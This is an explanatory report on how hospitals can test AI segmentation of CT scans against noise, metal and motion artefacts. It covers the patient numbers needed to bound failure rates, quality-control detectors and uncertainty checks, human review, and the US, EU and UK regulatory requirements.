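More importantly, their movement test leaves out motion within a slice, such as breathing and heartbeat, which is the kind that the 30% figure from Dasegowda and colleagues refers to. This motion can be simulated, but the correct outline would then be uncertain because the organ moves during the scan.

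Commercial products read DICOM files, which store the scanner settings with the image, so the altered copies need valid DICOM headers. A product that adapts to the stated kernel or slice thickness may behave unexpectedly if the header no longer matches the image. Before testing the altered copies, a hospital should pass an unaltered scan through the export software and confirm that the product's outline doesn't change.

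Highton and colleagues demonstrated the method on public networks, not on a commercial product. Five of the six authors founded or work for Aival, a company with a commercial interest in such testing. That is no reason to reject the method, but it would be good for a hospital without that interest to try it.

### How many patients does the test need?

A test that finds no failures doesn't show that failures never happen. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ patients is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

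$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Each test set in the study by Highton and colleagues had 30 patients. Even if a model has no failures on a test set of that size, its true failure rate could still be nearly 10%. With the 185 patients that Kang and colleagues used, the rate could still be as high as 1.6%. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% requires testing 299 patients without a failure.

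| Patients | Failures seen | Highest compatible rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 1 | 14.9% |
| 185 | 0 | 1.6% |
| 185 | 1 | 2.5% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 473 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 628 | 2 | 1.0% |

Requiring zero failures in 299 patients can also reject good products. A product with a true failure rate of 0.2% would pass only 55% of the time. If the test included 628 patients and allowed two failures, the same product would pass 87% of the time, and the guarantee would be just as strong.

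Corrupted copies don't add patients, so they don't lower these limits. The main advantage of simulation is that every fault can be tested on the same patients. Real faults take more work to collect. If 4% of a hospital's patients have a spinal implant, finding 299 of them means going through about 7,500 scans.

Testing many conditions also takes more patients. With ten conditions, the Bonferroni correction raises the confidence required for each from 95% to 99.5%, which increases the number of patients needed to show a rate below 1% from 299 to 528.

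Few hospitals can pay experts to outline 300 livers. One workable split, again an inference, is to outline about 30 scans fully for the simulated faults and have a radiologist judge 300 consecutive real scans as usable or not. Thirty patients are enough to measure a large average loss, and the 300 real scans give the failure rate under ordinary conditions. The real scans need to be consecutive or random because people who pick scans by hand tend to leave out the difficult ones.

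### Checking the scan before segmentation

Testing establishes the range of scans on which the product has performed acceptably. The product will still receive scans outside that range, so there must be a way to detect them.

The simplest check is a program, with no machine learning, that reads the slice thickness, kernel and tube current from the file, estimates the noise in HU, and holds back any scan beyond the tested limits. If the surgical unit tested up to 40 HU of noise, a scan with 55 HU would go to a person. This proposal is an inference. The check would miss most metal and motion artefacts because they don't show up in the scanner settings.

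Taifour and colleagues built a detector, SeSpeCT, that recognises the type of fault from the picture. It uses BioMedCLIP, an existing model that converts medical images and sentences into lists of numbers, placing matching images and sentences close together. They wrote three descriptions of a good CT image and five of a bad one. If $\mu_H$ and $\mu_L$ are the averages for the good and bad descriptions, the direction from bad to good is

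$$q = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_L}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_L \rVert}$$

and an image with normalised numbers $z$ gets the quality score $z^{\top}q$. The detector computes the same score for small patches, to find local faults, and adds features from the image's Fourier transform, where streaks and missing projections leave clear patterns. A small trained network turns all of this into a fault type and a severity.

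The detector's overall accuracy was 0.783 across ten classes (five single faults and five mixtures). The next table gives the results for the single faults. F1 combines the share of real cases the detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and the severity error is in levels on the four-level scale.

| Fault | F1 | Average severity error |
|---|---|---|
| Metal | 0.961 | 0.99 |
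| Blur | 0.960 | 0.39 |
| Streaks | 0.911 | 0.50 |
| Noise | 0.587 | 0.58 |
| Missing projections | 0.252 | 0.66 |

F1 ranged from 0.438 to 0.758 for the mixtures. The detector detects metal artefacts well, but its severity ratings for them are off by a whole level on average. Noise, the fault that matters most for low-dose scanning, is among its weaker classes.

These figures don't agree with the headline accuracy. Each misclassified slice counts as an error for two classes, the true one and the one the detector chose. The error rates for the ten classes add up to 0.604, so the detector misclassified half of that, 0.302 of the slices, and its accuracy was 0.698. That accuracy and the average F1 of 0.684 exactly match the results Taifour and colleagues give for a version without the Fourier features, so the table probably describes that weaker version. The full detector may be much better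 at spotting missing projections, but its scores for single faults remain unknown.

The most important missing number for a hospital is the false alarm rate. All ten classes in the reported results contain a fault, so the results don't show how often the detector would flag a clean scan. A detector that called every clean scan slightly noisy would be useless in practice but would score no worse on this test. The test slices also came from only three patients, and all the faults were simulated.

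### Checking the outline afterwards

A scan can look acceptable and still produce a bad outline, so a second check should examine the outline itself. *Diffusion-Based Quality Control of Medical Image Segmentations across Organs* (Marcianò, Chaptoukaev and colleagues, 2025) describes nnQC, a system that estimates an outline's Dice score without an expert's reference. nnQC needs only the scan and the finished outline, so it works with closed products.

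nnQC draws its own version of the correct outline and measures how far the product's outline departs from it. One network first learns what good outlines of an organ look like by compressing and rebuilding expert ones. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step, then generates a plausible outline from three inputs: the outline under test, the slice's position in the body, and features of the scan itself.

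Across 12 datasets, nnQC's estimated Dice score differed from the true score by 0.12 on average, with a correlation of 0.89. The developers also tested nnQC on AbdomenCT-1K after training it on other CT collections. Its average error was 0.08 for the spleen and 0.13 for the liver, compared with 0.17 and 0.14 for the best earlier method.

With an error of that size, if nnQC estimates 0.80, the true score could easily be 0.68 or 0.92. nnQC should catch an outline that misses half the liver, but it can't separate good outlines from adequate ones.

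The test may also overstate how well nnQC works. Marcianò and colleagues made the bad outlines by shrinking, enlarging or puncturing expert ones, or by adding stray blobs, so that Dice scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. Such a wide range makes a high correlation easier to reach. In routine use, most outlines would score around 0.90, and the check would have to find the few that don't. In a separate trial on real outputs from several segmentation models, nnQC ranked the models almost correctly, but the images were MRI and ultrasound scans of the heart.

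A more basic worry for degraded CT is that nnQC's main test paired damaged outlines with undamaged scans. Marcianò and colleagues assume that the image features stay reliable even when a scan is poor enough to spoil the segmentation, and a hospital would need to know whether that is true. The features matter, because an older method that looked only at the outline was off by 0.36 on average. If noise corrupts them, nnQC could approve a bad outline for the same reason that the product drew it. Running nnQC on the corrupted scans from the main pre-deployment test would settle the question with little extra work.

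### When the model reports its own uncertainty

Some networks can signal doubt themselves. Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal use Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network 30 times on the same image with randomly chosen parts switched off. Where the runs agree on one label with high confidence, the network is certain. For each voxel, they average the predicted probability $\bar{y}_c$ of each class $c$ over the runs and compute the entropy

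$$H = -\sum_c \bar{y}_c \log \bar{y}_c$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability. The average over a slice is its uncertainty score, and slices with a high score go to a person.

A test on synthetic brain MRI used AUROC to measure how well uncertainty separates failed slices from good ones. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Corruption at the middle severity | Mean Dice | AUROC |
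|---|---|---|
| Contrast shift | 0.205 | 0.992 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.911 | 0.843 |
| Blocked-out patches | 0.793 | 0.293 |
| Motion blur | 0.948 | 0.252 |
| Low resolution | 0.932 | 0.160 |
| Defocus blur | 0.948 | 0.109 |

A score below 0.5 means that the network assigned higher confidence to its failures than to its successes. For blur and low resolution, that may be chance, because few of the 120 test slices failed. The result for blocked-out patches is harder to attribute to chance, because the average Dice was clearly lower there. A small damaged area barely changes an average over the whole slice, and the network can assign high confidence to finding no tumour in a blank patch. Metal streaks in CT are also local, so this check might miss them too.

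Under the same noise, a single run of the network scored a mean of 0.486, and the average of 30 runs scored 0.911. Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal attribute the improvement to averaging, but they scored the single run on all 400 test slices and the 30 runs on 120 slices that contain a tumour. About half the slices in the collection have no tumour, and one false spot on such a slice gives a Dice score of 0. Many of the single run's failures may therefore be false tumours on healthy slices, which the uncertainty test left out.

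A hospital testing a closed product usually can't switch off parts of the network. The manufacturer might provide confidence values, but Highton and colleagues cite evidence that these identify unusual photographs with limited accuracy and do significantly worse in medical segmentation.

### Human review and retesting

Every automatic check creates work for the staff who review the outlines it flags. Suppose 2% of outlines fail, and a check catches 80% of the failures but also flags 10% of the good outlines. In 1,000 scans, it flags 16 of the 20 failures and 98 good outlines. Staff then review 114 outlines, of which only about one in seven is bad. If they recognise every failure they see, the four failures that the check missed remain, a rate of 0.4%.

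That condition needs its own test, because reviewers who find nothing wrong with six outlines out of seven may start approving them quickly, and a plausible outline on a noisy scan is hard to judge. A trial should mix known failures into the review queue and count how many of them the reviewers correct.

Specialist review can add a lot of work for little benefit. In the selective system that Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal propose, sending the most uncertain 25% of clean slices to a specialist raised the average Dice of the rest from 0.990 to 0.994. None of the 120 clean slices in their uncertainty test had failed, so review prevented no failures among them. A review threshold should be based on how many failures it prevents, which can only be measured with data that include failures.

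Approval also has to lapse when conditions change. Highton and colleagues cite studies in which MRI hardware and software updates altered images enough to distort measured brain volumes. After an update to the segmentation product, a hospital can rerun its stored test scans and review every patient whose result changed noticeably. After a scanner or reconstruction update, the stored scans are of little use because they came from the old system. The hospital needs new scans, first of a test object to measure noise and HU, then of a sample of patients.

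Between these events, simple measures can give an early warning: the share of outlines that are empty, the share that staff correct, and the monthly average volume of each organ. A sudden change in any of them would justify a retest. The choice of measures is inferred from the kinds of failure above, and no study here measured how quickly they reveal a problem.

### What do the rules require?

Regulators require manufacturers to show that a product performs as intended, but largely let them choose the tests. Much of the detailed regulatory text is advice.

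In the United States, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations place image-processing software, including segmentation functions, in the middle of three risk classes. Manufacturers generally need FDA clearance before selling it and must validate its design under the quality-system rules. They usually also follow the FDA's guidance documents, which, unlike these requirements, are not binding.

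The most relevant FDA guidance is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, issued as a draft in January 2025. It recommends test data that represent the intended patients and equipment, separate results for important subgroups, and a plan for monitoring performance after sale. Anyone preparing a submission should check for a later version. In 2022 guidance on quantitative imaging, the FDA also asks manufacturers to report the uncertainty of their software's measurements, which is more suitable for organ volumes than reporting a Dice score.

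A predetermined change control plan allows a manufacturer to update an AI product without a new submission for each change. The manufacturer describes the planned changes, their risks and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews the plan with the product. US law provides for such plans, and the FDA published final guidance on their contents in December 2024. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer must keep within it. A plan could cover retraining a network on noisier scans. A cleared product may therefore change after a hospital has tested it, so the purchase contract should require notice of every new version.

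In the European Union, Annex I of the Medical Device Regulation legally requires software to be repeatable and reliable and to perform in line with its intended use. Devices with a measuring function must be accurate enough for their purpose, and the manufacturer must state the limits of that accuracy. A hospital that builds and uses its own model can avoid some of the regulation's procedures under strict conditions, but it must still meet the relevant requirements of Annex I.

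The EU's AI Act adds more specific duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside body's assessment. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the product's life, and as much resilience as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the manufacturer defines in advance. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy. A low dose and a metal implant seem to be good examples.

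Those duties don't yet apply to medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of these duties would no longer apply to them directly. Manufacturers need to check the status of that proposal before they plan around Article 15.

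In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 are binding, and since June 2025 manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor devices in use. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency's guidance on AI devices is not binding. In England, two NHS clinical risk management standards cover health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys the software, so a hospital has to record the hazards of a segmentation product and how it controls them.

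The US, Canadian and British regulators published ten principles of good machine learning practice in 2021, and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum issued its own version in January 2025. These non-binding principles include testing models under clinically relevant conditions and monitoring them once they are in use.

| Text | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| FDA device and quality-system rules | Binding | Validation for the intended use |
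| FDA guidance on AI device software | Advice (draft of January 2025) | Representative data, subgroup results, monitoring |
| Authorised change control plan | Binding on its holder | Planned tests for each change |
| EU Medical Device Regulation, Annex I | Binding | Reliability, stated limits of accuracy |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 13 and 15 | Binding from August 2028 for devices, unless amended | Thresholds set in advance, robustness, disclosure |
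| UK device rules and NHS standards | Binding | Safety, monitoring, recorded hazards |
| Good machine learning practice | Advice | Testing in clinically relevant conditions |

None of these texts specifies which image corruptions to test or sets a minimum Dice score for CT segmentation. Article 9 comes closest because it requires thresholds, but the manufacturer chooses them. A product can therefore comply without being tested on deliberately degraded scans, and a hospital that wants such a test will have to ask for the results or run the test itself.
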